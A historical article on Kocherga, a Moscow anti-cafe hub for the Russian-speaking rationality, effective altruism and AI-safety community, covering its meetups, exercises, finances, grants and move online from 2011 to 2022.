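# Kocherga and the Russian-speaking LessWrong and AI safety community

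## From the first Russian LessWrong meetups to the opening of Kocherga, 2011–2015

Kocherga was a venue in Moscow where people interested in rationality, effective altruism and the risks of artificial intelligence met from September 2015. Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyukhin, a programmer, and Pion Gaibaryan, a philosophy graduate, founded it. It was an anti-cafe: visitors paid for their time there, and tea, cookies and board games were free. The community around it began earlier, with meetups of people who read the English-language forum LessWrong. Matyukhin has written that the physical space closed during the COVID pandemic, that the project continued online for two years, and that it was "mostly dead" after the war in Ukraine started and he left Russia.

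Most public information about the early years comes from the organizers, especially Matyukhin's *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018), a retrospective and appeal for donations. Readers can check parts of it against old meetup announcements on LessWrong.

### The ideas that brought people together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded LessWrong in March 2009. According to EA Forum's *LessWrong*, he started it with posts he had written for an earlier blog, arranged in thematic series to be read in order. These posts, known as the Sequences, later became a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. They cover how people form beliefs, how they go wrong, and what probability theory and cognitive psychology suggest doing about it. Gaibaryan admired them with reservations. In HSE's *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, an interview for the Moscow university where she took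 her master's degree, she called Yudkowsky a good popularizer but "not original", saying that any philosophy graduate would notice his debts to Russell and Popper.

She also explained what the group meant by rationality. Epistemic rationality concerns which tools are best for learning about the world, and instrumental rationality is the skill of applying what you know to real tasks. Her example of a bad inference that does practical harm was a person who fails to get up at seven two mornings in a row and concludes that they can't.

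The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US organization, teaches instrumental rationality in workshops. Its founders filed the paperwork in July 2011, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

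These four interests are connected, though from outside they look like separate hobbies. One link is Yudkowsky, who was worried about AI before he wrote the Sequences and wrote them partly so that more people could think clearly about it. Another is the argument that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible with limited time and money needs accurate beliefs about which problems are large and which are solvable. Some people who compare problems this way conclude that powerful AI with the wrong goals is the largest, and so turn to alignment. Accepting the first step doesn't require accepting the last, and the Moscow programmes gave far more time to psychology and argument than to AI.

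### Borrowed rooms, 2011–2014

The first Moscow meetup took place on 2 July 2011 in a building of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. About 15 people came, according to a comment under the announcement, *Meetup: Less Wrong Moscow* (2011). They discussed what rationality means and whether it is rational to choose immortality. The commenter thought the main result was connecting people interested in rationality and in "AI friendliness", an older name for roughly what is now called alignment.

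*We Don't Drink Vodka (LW Moscow report)*, posted in March 2013 by a forum user called Yuu, gives a later start date of May 2012, when five people met at a Subway restaurant. Matyukhin, who attended neither that meeting nor the one in 2011, names Yuu and another user, turchin, among the organizers of 2011–2012. Perhaps the 2011 meeting led to few regular meetups, and Yuu built the group that lasted. By the autumn of 2012 it drew eight to ten people, and Yuu was pushing it away from pure discussion and towards exercises.

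Matyukhin joined in January 2013. He worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, and could get the group a room there. The announcement for 19 January, *Moscow: Applied Rationality* (2013), listed the venue as the office of Yandex Money, the company's payments business. Yuu immediately noticed that the meetups were better organized and that new people kept coming.

Matyukhin reports that attendance grew from 8–10 at the start of 2013 to 30–40, and sometimes 50, by the middle of 2014. Yuu's figures for early 2013 are a little higher, with an average of 13 and a latest count of 17, which makes the growth less steep but still large. *Moscow meet up* (2014), the programme for 8 June 2014, splits the afternoon into two parallel streams, which is consistent with this growth because a group of ten would be unlikely to need them.

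At the end of 2014 some of the key members left after what Matyukhin calls "some drama"; he doesn't name them or say what caused it. Their departure ended the group's first serious attempt at a CFAR-style workshop. A workshop in Russian would have been useful because Yuu had reported that only a few members spoke English well enough to attend CFAR's own. CFAR was interested in Russian readers too. In October 2014, *CFAR is coming to the UK* (Tara, 2014) invited members of a Saint Petersburg mailing list to apply for workshops in England that November.

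On 25 January 2015 a separate "LW lecture centre" held its first meeting in another Moscow anti-cafe. In the announcement, *Moscow LW lecture centre meetup* (2015), its organizers asked readers not to confuse it with the club at Yandex. They gave no reason for starting a second group, so it is unclear whether it grew out of the quarrel.

### What people did at the meetups

*Moscow Meetup: Codename Felix* (2014) gives the plan for a fairly typical afternoon, on 14 September. The meetup was to run from two until at least seven or eight, with a talk on the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's "implementation intentions" (plans of the form "when this happens, I will do that"), followed by a calibration exercise, a debate and games. *Moscow meet up*, for 22 June, lists stranger topics, with reports on nootropics (drugs taken in the hope of thinking better) and extraterrestrial intelligence. Short talks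 on individual cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgment, were common.

The debates followed the Karl Popper format from school debating, in which one team defends a proposition, the other attacks it, and the two sides question each other between speeches. For a debate on whether scientific copyright can be good, *Regular Moscow meetup* had settled the teams at the previous meeting.

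Calibration is the skill of matching your confidence to how often you are right, so that things you call 90% certain turn out true about nine times in ten. Yuu ran the exercise in two blocks of ten questions. In the first, players gave ranges that they felt 90% sure contained some quantity, such as the wingspan of a Boeing 737. A player whose ranges contained the right answer only seven times in ten was overconfident. In the second, players marked statements true or false and gave the probability that each answer was right. Yuu gave the example of a player whose stated probabilities average 0.73 and who scores 6.5 out of 10, with half a point for an answer given at 50%, and counted this as good calibration. This is weak evidence, because luck alone can easily move a ten-question score by a point either way. One LessWrong reader made the same objection and recommended 20 to 30 rounds.

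Another regular activity needed no materials. The organizers split people into pairs, and one person in each pair named one of their own beliefs to examine, which the two then discussed for a fixed time. The group called this "belief investigation" or "structuring". *Moscow meetup: Quantum physics is fun*, the plan for 26 October 2014, lists it under the second name, alongside a talk on quantum theory. Matyukhin liked the exercise because it was easy to organize, sometimes changed people's minds, and never got stale. Unlike in a debate, neither partner has a side to defend, because the person who holds the belief has volunteered it for examination.

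Fallacymania was the group's own invention, and Matyukhin credits the user Alexander230 and a few others with developing it. The game was on the June 2014 programme by name. Two weeks earlier, the organizers had scheduled a game called "Guess the incorrect argument", which may have been an early version. The rules post, *Fallacymania*, specifies 3 to 20 players, large printed sheets of fallacies and a deck of fallacy cards. Some players are debaters, who deliberately use fallacies in their arguments, and the rest are guessers. As soon as a debater finishes a statement, a guesser can name the fallacy in it and earn points for a correct answer. The two sides can swap roles afterwards. Alexander230 (2025) put a third edition on sale in April 2025, after the venue had closed.

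The game is limited as training because guessers know that the debaters are cheating and have the full list of tricks in front of them. They would have neither advantage in ordinary conversation. Playing the debater may teach more, since debaters build a bad argument on purpose and find out how good it can sound.

### Yudcoins, and how a bet tests a belief

The organizers also wanted people to stake something on their opinions. They first tried prediction markets, in which participants trade on whether an event will happen and the market price serves as the group's estimate of its probability. In Moscow, they ran the market on a shared whiteboard. Matyukhin says they tried it a few times and people quickly lost interest.

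So they invented a currency that any two people could bet with directly, without a whiteboard, and named it the yudcoin after Yudkowsky. "No, we're not a phyg, I promise," Matyukhin added when he explained this to LessWrong readers. "Phyg" is "cult" in a simple letter-shift cipher, an old joke on the forum. At first each meetup used a different cheap object as yudcoins, such as pasta tubes, buttons or rubber bands. Printed cards came later. Matyukhin dates them to the opening of Kocherga, but a comment under the October 2014 announcement already describes yudcoins as visiting cards.

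Suppose, for example, that one member is 80% sure that more than forty people will come next time, and another is 60% sure. She stakes three yudcoins against his one that they will. By her estimate, she has a 0.8 chance of winning one coin and a 0.2 chance of losing three, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 of a coin. By his, he has a 0.4 chance of winning three and a 0.6 chance of losing one, an expected gain of 0.6, so both should be glad to accept. Staking *a* coins to win *b* breaks even at a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 75%, and any odds that break even between 60% and 80% will suit both members.

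The first test comes before anyone knows the result. If she hesitates at three to one, she probably doesn't believe her own 80%, because at that confidence the bet is in her favour. The two also have to agree on what would count as forty people, and vague opinions often fail at this stage. Yuu taught a version that needs no opponent. You choose between winning a prize if your statement is true and winning the same prize in a random draw, where your chance of winning is the probability you stated. You are probably overconfident if you prefer the draw, and probably underconfident if you prefer to rely on your statement.

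The second test is the outcome. One outcome is weak evidence, since a well-judged 80% claim still fails one time in five, but over dozens of bets a person who habitually overstates their confidence will run out of coins. It is hard to know how much this happened in Moscow, because Matyukhin doesn't report how many bets people made or who won them. The coins were also just pasta tubes, and losing three of them hurt only a person's pride, so people could accept bets they would have refused with real money.

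### The decision to open a permanent space

By 2015 the free room at Yandex had become awkward to use. In April Slava, in *Moscow: meta-model, epistemology, tabooing, etc.*, asked visitors to register in advance to avoid trouble with the building's security. By the end of May the guards wanted him to meet every visitor in person, he wrote in *Moscow: epistemology, framing, new project announcement* (2015), and somebody else had taken one of the company's halls that day. According to *Moscow: existential risks, case-method, epistemic logic* (2015), most people at the previous meetup had backed a proposal for fewer lectures and more activities and joint projects, so the June programme had one talk, by turchin, on possible futures with friendly and unfriendly AI. A company conference hall was unsuitable for joint projects because they need a room that people can come back to during the week.

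The founders date their decision differently. Matyukhin says he and Pion (he uses only her first name) settled on the idea around the end of 2014 and "started scheming". Gaibaryan, whose surname HSE also spells Gaybaryan, told the university they decided in 2015. They probably had the idea first and committed to it some months later. The "new project" in the title of the May announcement may have been Kocherga, though the text does not name it.

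Gaibaryan had begun doctoral study at HSE's Institute of Education but gave it up. She recalled telling Alexander Sidorkin, an academic there, that she wanted to save the world and wanted people to live better. He answered that people could become smarter but that it wouldn't help them. By her account, she and Matyukhin were drinking tea one evening when they decided it was time to open Kocherga and went to look for a building. She drew up a plan and a budget, which was "all in tatters from the very beginning". She said Alexey Turchin, who gave talks on global risks, also helped form the space.

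An anti-cafe was an easy choice of format. These venues, which charge by the minute, had been multiplying in Russian cities since the first, Ziferblat, opened in Moscow in 2011, and the fees would cover at least part of the rent. Matyukhin paid the initial costs, and then most of the venue's losses over its first three years, with savings from a Yandex stock option bonus of about $50,000–100,000 in total. Gaibaryan also said that Matyukhin's savings and the Yandex option had paid for the project. Both are insiders, but neither had much to gain from inventing a private subsidy, especially when the venue was asking for donations.

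On 2 August 2015 the group was still meeting at Yandex, where the programme included a talk on effective altruism and another debate (*Regular Moscow meetup: effective altruism, debates, hypothesis formulation*, 2015). That month the founders had a relatively affordable place to rent, and in September they opened it to the public. The LessWrong meetups moved there too. According to a later announcement, *Moscow meetup: science research issues, global risks*, the group was still meeting every two weeks, now in "our new anticafe 'Kocherga'".

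*Kocherga* is the Russian word for a fireplace poker. Matyukhin explains the name as a reference to a quarrel between the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Karl Popper at a Cambridge club in October 1946. They were arguing about whether philosophy has real problems or only puzzles that arise from language, and Wittgenstein was holding a poker. Witnesses disagreed for decades about whether he had threatened Popper with it.

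## How Kocherga worked and who paid for it, 2015–2021

In August 2018, Matyukhin described the venue to LessWrong readers in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*. Kocherga then occupied four rooms in the semi-basement of an apartment house. The largest, the lecture room, was 50 square metres and held 20 people comfortably and up to 40 when necessary. The GEB Room was named after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on patterns in mathematics, art and music. The Chinese Room already had Chinese-style wallpaper when the founders moved in, which prompted them to name it after John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any of it.

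The smallest room, the Summer Room, had metal-halide lamps for light therapy in winter. Gaibaryan told HSE that she and Matyukhin had planned a brightly lit room before they started looking for premises, because many of the people they expected were depressed. They also expected introverts, so they provided badges showing what kinds of contact a person welcomed. A red letter meant the wearer didn't want to be disturbed.

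Kocherga had about 1,000 visits a month. At least 150 different people came, but Matyukhin could recognize returning visitors only by their club cards, which not everyone took. He also couldn't say how many came for rationality, since some used the rooms just to work.

### A week at Kocherga

The venue hosted 40–50 public events a month, each with three to thirty people. A typical week began on Monday with a "rationality dojo", a practice session for a single technique, and a mathematics seminar on combinatorics. Tuesday was for street epistemology, described below. On Wednesday an outside speaker gave a talk, and people played Fallacymania and other home-made games in the evening. Thursday's session was on nonviolent communication, a method for talking through conflicts without blame, and Friday's was a reading club for the Sequences. Saturday had a talk on psychology, and the week ended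 with the regular LessWrong meetup, where topics ranged from Keynesian economics to decision theory.

Street epistemology drew the largest regular crowd, about 20 people every week. It had grown out of the paired "belief investigation" of the Yandex years. In 2017, two members of the community proposed running it as a separate meetup, using a method that already had a following abroad. In street epistemology, the person with the belief also rates their confidence in it from zero to a hundred, and their partner asks how they arrived at it. The usual topics are religion and pseudoscience, which Matyukhin thought made the meetings easier for newcomers than the Sequences.

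The programme had been much smaller early on. Gaibaryan described LessWrong meetings every three weeks, a practical class that Matyukhin taught on Fridays, and talks by science popularizers. It grew partly because other people took over events. For example, after Matyukhin ran two one-day trainings in nonviolent communication, a participant volunteered to hold weekly sessions and was still running them more than a year later. Matyukhin also wrote software that posted announcements to three websites and collected attendance figures. By his estimate, it cut the work on each event from 20–30 minutes to about five, which saves at least eleven hours a month at 45 events a month.

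### Why there was no poetry

Matyukhin turned away art classes, poetry evenings and yoga trainings, though he might make an exception for an organizer the community already knew. Most Russian anti-cafes catered to school and university students, with board games, film clubs and the party game Mafia. He feared that Kocherga would drift towards the same programme if it accepted popular events one at a time. He called his rule a Schelling fence, meaning a line drawn at a conspicuous point because there is no obvious place to stop beyond it. He also thought an unusual programme would show unusual people that the place was for them.

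Matyukhin had the same argument about the rule dozens of times. People told him that art, history or music would bring in more visitors, and that it would be a pity if Kocherga closed because its interests were so obscure. Some added that they didn't understand the mathematics and felt excluded. He accepted that the rule meant fewer visitors and less income, and thought it was worth it.

The venue's prices suggest that he was giving up less income than his critics supposed. Fifteen people at a two-hour poetry evening would have paid about $72, or roughly $310 a month for a weekly event. Covering a monthly loss of $1,500 would have taken about five such evenings a week, which would have changed the character of the venue. The better argument for a wider programme is that some people might have come for the poetry and stayed for the paid workshops, which this estimate leaves out. Matyukhin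 used popular science to attract people in this way. One organizer invited outside speakers once or twice a week, and some of their listeners later joined the community. Matyukhin also gave way on video games, and the venue got two PlayStations after a long time without consoles.

### The workshop

The founders had originally set out to run workshops. They put together a two-day programme mostly from published posts about CFAR's techniques and from the research behind them.

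The first day included goal factoring, in which you list the goals an activity serves and look for better ways to reach each one. In a premortem, you imagine that your plan has already failed and ask what went wrong. A class on expected utility covered how people should choose and how they do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that people whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions act as if they were maximizing the average value of some measure of utility. Prospect theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people depart from this, for instance by weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

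The second day covered trigger-action plans, which the 2014 meetup had called "implementation intentions", and aversion factoring, which means working out why you avoid something. Participants also practised "internal double crux", a structured dialogue between two of your own conflicting impulses. The class on probabilities taught them to start from a reference group and adjust with Bayes' theorem. If one in ten start-ups like yours succeeds, the odds of success are 1 to 9. If you then sign a large customer, which you think is three times as likely for a start-up that will succeed as for one that will fail, you multiply the odds by three to get 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

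Between 2016 and August 2018 the team ran 15 of these workshops, one of them in Saint Petersburg, and three longer courses with the same content. More than 150 people completed the programme. Groups had 6 to 15 people, with one or two places free or heavily discounted. In 2018 Matyukhin doubled the price from $160 to $320 (20,000 roubles) and saw no significant drop in sales.

He had never attended a CFAR workshop. In the winter before the retrospective, a CFAR graduate gave him its handbook, and he found that it covered the same topics as Kocherga's training and didn't contradict it. This is reasonable evidence that Kocherga copied CFAR's training faithfully, but there is much less evidence about whether the training helped anyone. He believed that Kocherga had changed many people's lives for the better, and he planned to research the training's effects.

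### The budget

Kocherga charged visitors 2.5 roubles ($0.04) a minute, or about $2.40 an hour. Regulars could buy a monthly pass for $40–80. Matyukhin estimated that an ordinary cafe, which competes for the same premises, earns about $10 an hour from each customer. To pay its monthly rent of $3,500 from per-minute fees alone, Kocherga needed about 1,460 visitor-hours a month, or nearly an hour and a half per visit.

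| Average monthly costs, August 2018 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 |
| Receptionists and a full-time manager | 1,700 |
| Matyukhin's living expenses | 1,000 |
| Taxes | 900 |
| Tea, coffee, cookies and other supplies | 800 |
| Repairs and new equipment | 500 |
| Cleaning | 300 |
| **Total** | **8,700** |

Time fees brought in $5,000–5,500 a month, which implies an average visit of a little over two hours. Workshops and other trainings added $1,500–3,500. Total monthly revenue was between $6,000 and $9,000, depending on the season and whether the team had skipped a workshop. Without the workshops, visits would have had to average more than three and a half hours to cover costs.

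Gaibaryan had never expected much profit, and told HSE University that Kocherga was "an anti-business". She gave the interview in 2016 or later, since *Pion Gaibaryan*, HSE's shorter version of it, describes her as a rational thinking coach from 2016. Kocherga then charged 2 roubles a minute, and she thought 50 visitors a day would cover costs of about 300,000 roubles. In 2018, when costs were higher, it averaged about 33 visitors a day.

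According to Matyukhin, the venue lost $1,000–3,000 a month, but the losses were shrinking. A monthly loss of $1,500 was normal in 2017 but considered bad by the summer of 2018. At that rate, three years of losses would total $36,000–108,000, which is consistent with the size of the Yandex bonus that covered most of them. A crowdfunding campaign in 2017 raised $7,000, enough to cover two to seven months of losses.

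The accounts also understate what the founders contributed. Matyukhin worked full-time and drew only his living expenses, half of which went on his own rent. As a sole proprietor, he was personally liable for any debts. The lecturers were unpaid, at least when Gaibaryan spoke to HSE.

By August 2018 the savings were almost gone, and at some points in the month there was no cash at all. The lease ran from year to year, and the landlord was trying to sell the premises for $250,000, according to Matyukhin. The air conditioning was barely tolerable, and he couldn't afford the $5,000 to replace it. He opened a page on Patreon, a site for regular donations, and wrote that $1,000 a month would greatly improve Kocherga's chances and $2,000 would make its survival fairly secure. Three readers who gave figures in the comments pledged $20, $30 and $50.

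Matyukhin compared Kocherga with Berkeley REACH, a donation-funded community space for rationalists and effective altruists in California. He did so cautiously, because he had never been there and was relying on a written account. The main difference was that Kocherga charged for entry. He admitted that this kept some people out, but expected that free rooms in Moscow would fill up with people looking for somewhere to work, and he would then need another way to limit numbers. He also had six or seven paid receptionists, who recorded when each visitor arrived and left. Unlike REACH, Kocherga didn't let people sleep there, because the basement had no shower and the residents upstairs might have taken it for an illegal hostel and had it evicted.

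### The search for a grant

Several readers of the retrospective asked why EA funders weren't already paying for Kocherga. Matyukhin wondered whether Kocherga being a business would cause legal problems, and he had heard that non-profits could be politically complicated in Russia. One commenter assured him that most grantees were private individuals. Another thought he had a plausible case, but that Kocherga's focus on rationality rather than EA might be an obstacle.

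In December 2018 he applied for a community building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA warned him that the bar would be higher because he was applying between rounds, then turned him down and invited him to reapply. The next round, in February 2019, had a budget of only $150,000, and he stayed out of it to avoid competing with a separate team, EA Russia. He also approached the EA Meta Fund, which supported efforts to build the EA movement. The fund wasn't interested for the moment and suggested he apply for CEA's community building grant.

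Matyukhin gave this account in a comment on his post *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), where he called the venue "still financially troubled". He was replying to someone who wrote as a member of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an EA grant fund, and who had urged him to apply. He had assumed that the fund wasn't relevant to Kocherga. In April 2019 the fund announced a round of grants totaling $875,150, including $50,000 for Matyukhin and $50,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization.

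The Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, *April 2019* (2019), includes part of his application. He argued that few EA communities grow from holding a monthly meetup into much larger, more productive groups, because doing so takes a lot of organizational and technical infrastructure. He said Kocherga was building that infrastructure and could become a model for other cities. Its team wanted to hire two more people, improve the workshops and build a website where members could announce private meetups or find partners for coaching. He also saw a danger in pursuing size for its own sake, since a large community of people who called themselves EAs without sharing the movement's virtues would be a bad result.

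Kocherga's growth from a meetup every two weeks to more than forty events a month was good evidence that a group could make that transition, but weaker evidence that others could follow. A group elsewhere could copy the event software and the workshop plan, but it would also need a founder with tens of thousands of dollars to lose and several years to devote to it. Even in Moscow, the infrastructure wasn't enough to sustain an EA group. A core team of five or six people formed in 2016, but Matyukhin wrote in 2018 that "eventually it all fizzled out".

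Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on LessWrong, wrote the case for the grant. He was struck by the size of the Russian community and what it had done, including translating the Sequences and distributing printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Yudkowsky's novel. He thought Kocherga's team ran events well while preserving a culture of careful thinking. He saw some value in having people who could take opportunities open only to Russian speakers, particularly in AI alignment policy, though he found this hard to judge. But he expected most intellectual progress to happen in English, so he cared a good deal about whether talented people and ideas could move from Russia to the groups already working on the long-term future. Matyukhin had made a similar appeal to donors in 2018, suggesting that some visitors might go into AI safety or move to the United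 States.

One of Habryka's two main doubts was that the group in Moscow would pay less attention to good reasoning after taking on an EA identity, as he had seen happen with local and student groups. Kocherga's record reassured him somewhat, but the search for money was probably pushing it in that direction. Its August 2018 appeal was almost entirely about rationality, while its application about six months later was about building EA communities, which is what the funders paid for.

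Habryka's other doubt was that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community. He thought the language barrier was a large part of the reason. That seems fair, since Matyukhin, the main person reporting on Kocherga in English, described his own English writing as "quite sluggish". Habryka's impression is therefore weak evidence about the community's talent, but it shows that little of its work had reached the people deciding on grants.

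Habryka was wrong to call Kocherga "a financially self-sustaining anti-cafe". The accounts in the retrospective he relied on show monthly losses, which one man covered from his savings, and the grant application included a request for help with current expenses "until we become profitable on our own". His description elsewhere in the write-up, "largely self-sufficient", was more accurate. In 2018, revenue covered about 70% of costs in a poor month and all of them in the best month. The mistake doesn't weaken the case for the grant, since a self-sustaining venue would have needed the money less. At the 2018 rate of loss, $50,000 would have lasted between 17 and 50 months, though two new salaries would have used it up faster.

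### The move online

Matyukhin's announcement of the regular LessWrong meetups for January 2020 still gave an address on Bolshaya Dorogomilovskaya in western Moscow. The physical space closed during the COVID pandemic, and Kocherga moved its events to Zoom. In 2021, about a year after the move, Matyukhin reported 8–12 events and 100–120 registrations a week, and some paid online trainings.

The number of events had barely changed, since 40–50 a month is 9–12 a week. Attendance is harder to compare with the roughly 100 a week that Habryka had estimated in 2019, because people who register for an online event don't always turn up. The club had also lost its casual visitors, including those who came to work or sit under the lamps, and with them the time fees that had been its main source of income. But as an online club it didn't need to pay for rent, cleaning and supplies, which had made up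 more than half of the 2018 budget.

Matyukhin's figures come from a reply to Nuño Sempere, a researcher who was checking what had become of the fund's earlier grants. Sempere (2021) rated 23 of them in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, mostly after a brief search of Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, to get most of the value of an evaluation in a small part of the time. Eleven grants had done as well as expected or better, six had done worse, and there was too little information to judge the other six. Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, one of which rated Kocherga's grant "as successful as expected".

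This was a cautious judgment based on little evidence. Sempere noted that the project was difficult for a non-Russian to evaluate, and relied on the 2018 retrospective, Matyukhin's LessWrong profile and his reply, all written by Matyukhin himself. Matyukhin said the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which it became financially independent. The first claim is plausible given the losses of 2018. The second is possible, but without accounts for 2020 it is unclear whether the venue ever broke even or whether the club covered its costs only once it no longer had rent to pay. Matyukhin also said he had felt somewhat burnt out and was now more optimistic about Kocherga's value from an EA point of view. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier. The published assessment doesn't cover the two extra staff, the website or the plan to give other cities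 a model to copy.

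## Reading groups, AI safety meetings and translations up to February 2022

The Sequences reading club kept going when Kocherga moved online. Its shared notes have five dated entries, from 17 August 2020 to 28 February 2022, covering essays by several writers and one lecture. The club had met on Fridays in 2018, but four of these entries fall on a Monday. At the top of the shared notes, the organizers asked members to write down what they would now do differently, what they still didn't understand, what they disagreed with, and anything new and valuable. The club kept separate summaries of the first two volumes of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

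Sessions typically began with a summary, followed by questions and then discussion. In August 2020 the club read an essay by Scott Alexander, the American psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander was answering Arthur Chu, a quiz-show champion who thought that LessWrong's scruples about honest argument led to defeat in politics. Members summarized Alexander's defence of civility section by section, then asked whether his examples of honour between enemies still applied to modern war, and why his list of left-wing victories stopped at the Second World War, given that the right had grown since then.

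Later that month they read Alexander's warning against practising on easy targets such as creationists and homeopaths. He argued that people who spend their time refuting them come to think false beliefs are always obvious, and so stop looking for their own. This was awkward for Kocherga, whose street epistemology evenings had mostly dealt with religion and pseudoscience.

### The session of 16 August 2021

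The fullest entry is for Alexander's *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, an essay about whether argument can change people's minds. Alexander was replying to journalists who had concluded, after the votes of 2016, that facts and logic don't work on the public. He thought hardly anyone had tried using them. For him, a real debate requires two people who have met to debate, are both willing in principle to change their minds, stay polite, don't try to score points and keep to one topic, which excludes an article with comments underneath. He added that even a good debate changes minds slowly.

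Alexander's central idea is that some weapons are "asymmetric", meaning they work better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since fascists can hit as hard as anti-fascists. Emotional films are too, since a tobacco company can make one as moving as a health ministry's. A side that wins with symmetric weapons wins by luck. Reasoned debate is asymmetric because it gives the truth a small advantage, though the effect is noisy and debates are hard to hold on a large scale. He also asks how people who believe that facts don't persuade half the population know they are in the other half.

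The club objected that facts are symmetric too, because both sides can use them against each other, so any asymmetry must lie in the method and in how people approach a discussion. That is a fair criticism of campaigns to publicize facts, but a weaker one of Alexander's argument, since a debate lets the other side supply whatever has been left out. The club also objected that "Brexit is bad" is not a fact and does not follow from facts alone, since people who want different things can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Somebody added that in some circles they knew, "scientists say" counted against a claim.

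The members also discussed an example from the essay in which two researchers got opposite results on whether correcting people makes them more stubborn, then ran a new study together. They asked why this kind of cooperation is so rare if being sure you're right doesn't rule it out. The suggested explanations were that people don't cooperate by default and it takes a strong culture to change that, that the more respected researcher has more reputation to lose, and that the idea doesn't occur to people.

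The notes don't identify the speakers or record whether anyone changed their mind. No entry lists anything to do differently, although that was the organizers' first question. The notes are good evidence that members read critically, but much weaker evidence that the reading affected what they did.

In December 2021 the club discussed four essays by Nate Soares on caring about the world without being driven by guilt. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time. One suggestion was that he had taken responsibility for existential risks so seriously that he needed a way to look at the world without breaking down.

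The last entry is a lecture on the whole of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, dated 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Most of it dealt with cognitive biases and how to find your own false beliefs. Near the end, the lecturer discussed how to put knowledge into an AI and then how to create friendly AI. The only note on friendly AI is that it's naive to expect that "an AI will come and put things in order". This presumably summarizes Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI won't be benevolent unless people work out how to make it so.

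### AI safety at Kocherga

There seems to be no public record of an AI safety reading group at Kocherga. Some members cared a great deal about AI safety, though, and a disagreement over it helped end the 2016 effective altruism team.

The team formed because introductory EA talks had become stale. It had a task board, but Matyukhin recalled that it wasn't clear what members were supposed to do. Those who thought AI safety was "the one true cause" mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science, discuss problems in utilitarianism, and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or somewhere similar. Others argued that you shouldn't have to be a hardcore rationalist to do something useful, and that the group should work on local causes, or at least not discourage people from it. Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, had little appeal because Russian incomes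 were much lower than American ones.

Matyukhin blamed the team's end on a lack of time, shared vision and organizational capacity. This disagreement over vision probably made the other two problems worse. A person can study alone for a job abroad, and anyone who gets one leaves the group, so the members most committed to AI safety had the least reason to build something in Moscow. The others had no agreed project to offer instead. Several attempts to restart the team had failed by 2018, when Matyukhin thought that one enthusiastic person with managerial skills and ten hours a week could make the movement much more active.

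The best-documented AI safety event at the venue was a one-day conference. The announcement, *Mini-conference “Near-term AI safety”*, gives the date as Saturday 14 October. The year must have been 2017, the only one in which 14 October fell on a Saturday while Kocherga's rooms were open. Sergey Shegurin spoke on whether human-level AI was possible within ten years. Alexey Turchin then spoke on the global risks AI might pose before superintelligence, and Jonathan Yan argued in English, by Skype from Hong Kong, that general AI was nearer than people thought. Visitors paid the usual per-minute fee, about 450 roubles for three hours.

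The organizers wrote that if recent progress in neural networks continued, AI near human level might appear in five to ten years, with a significant probability of a global catastrophe. This was a very short timeline for 2017, and it made the conference more urgent than most of Kocherga's programme. The conference dealt with forecasts and catastrophe scenarios, and none of its three talks was mainly about technical research on how to make AI safe.

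A separate team, EA Russia, wanted to fill this gap. Its October 2018 strategy, *Plans and Goals*, made technical AI safety a high priority and general community growth a medium one. The team had five to seven committed organizers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. They believed that Russian AI researchers had not yet publicly dismissed AI safety as a Luddite or philosophical concern, and so could take it up without losing face. The organizers hoped to reach these researchers first, present AI safety as a mostly technical problem, and discuss human extinction only in private.

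This might have been good tactics, but it had a drawback. Many people work on AI safety because they think the stakes are high, and researchers who hear only about the technical problems may reasonably choose to work on other technical problems that pay better.

One organizer had applied for a grant to study the field from December to March. Afterwards, he planned to give talks at a machine learning seminar at Yandex, teach short courses at mathematics camps, and start a weekly reading group in Moscow for winners of mathematics and programming competitions. The group would meet at an unnamed "leading AI institution". This is the closest thing on record to an AI safety paper group in Moscow, but there is no sign that it ever met, and it would not have met at Kocherga.

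### Saint Petersburg

By 2018 Alexey Ivanov, who lived in Saint Petersburg, was the main promoter of effective altruism in Russia. Matyukhin credited him with running the movement's online resources, giving introductory talks and organizing AI safety meetups, but didn't describe the meetups or say how many people came. EA Russia also listed weekly discussions in the city, led by Ivanov or a colleague.

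The same year, a representative of the Russian EA movement recorded an interview during a LessWrong meetup at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, shortly before a summer school on AI safety in Prague. The interview gives a better idea of how these conversations went. The interviewee, a programmer who built fast software for machine learning, republished it in machine translation as Vardanian (2025).

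Vardanian was going to Prague partly because it fitted in with another trip. He wasn't worried about a strong AI enslaving people. He argued that a weaker mind can't understand a stronger one, so there is no point in discussing what such an AI would do. When the interviewer brought up Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, Vardanian, who hadn't read it, replied that he hardly read any fiction.

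The argument overlooks that people who worry about AI usually predict the outcome rather than the specific actions that lead to it. You can predict that you'll lose to a chess champion without knowing the champion's next move. If Vardanian was right that nobody can foresee what a much smarter system would do, that is also a reason to be careful about building one.

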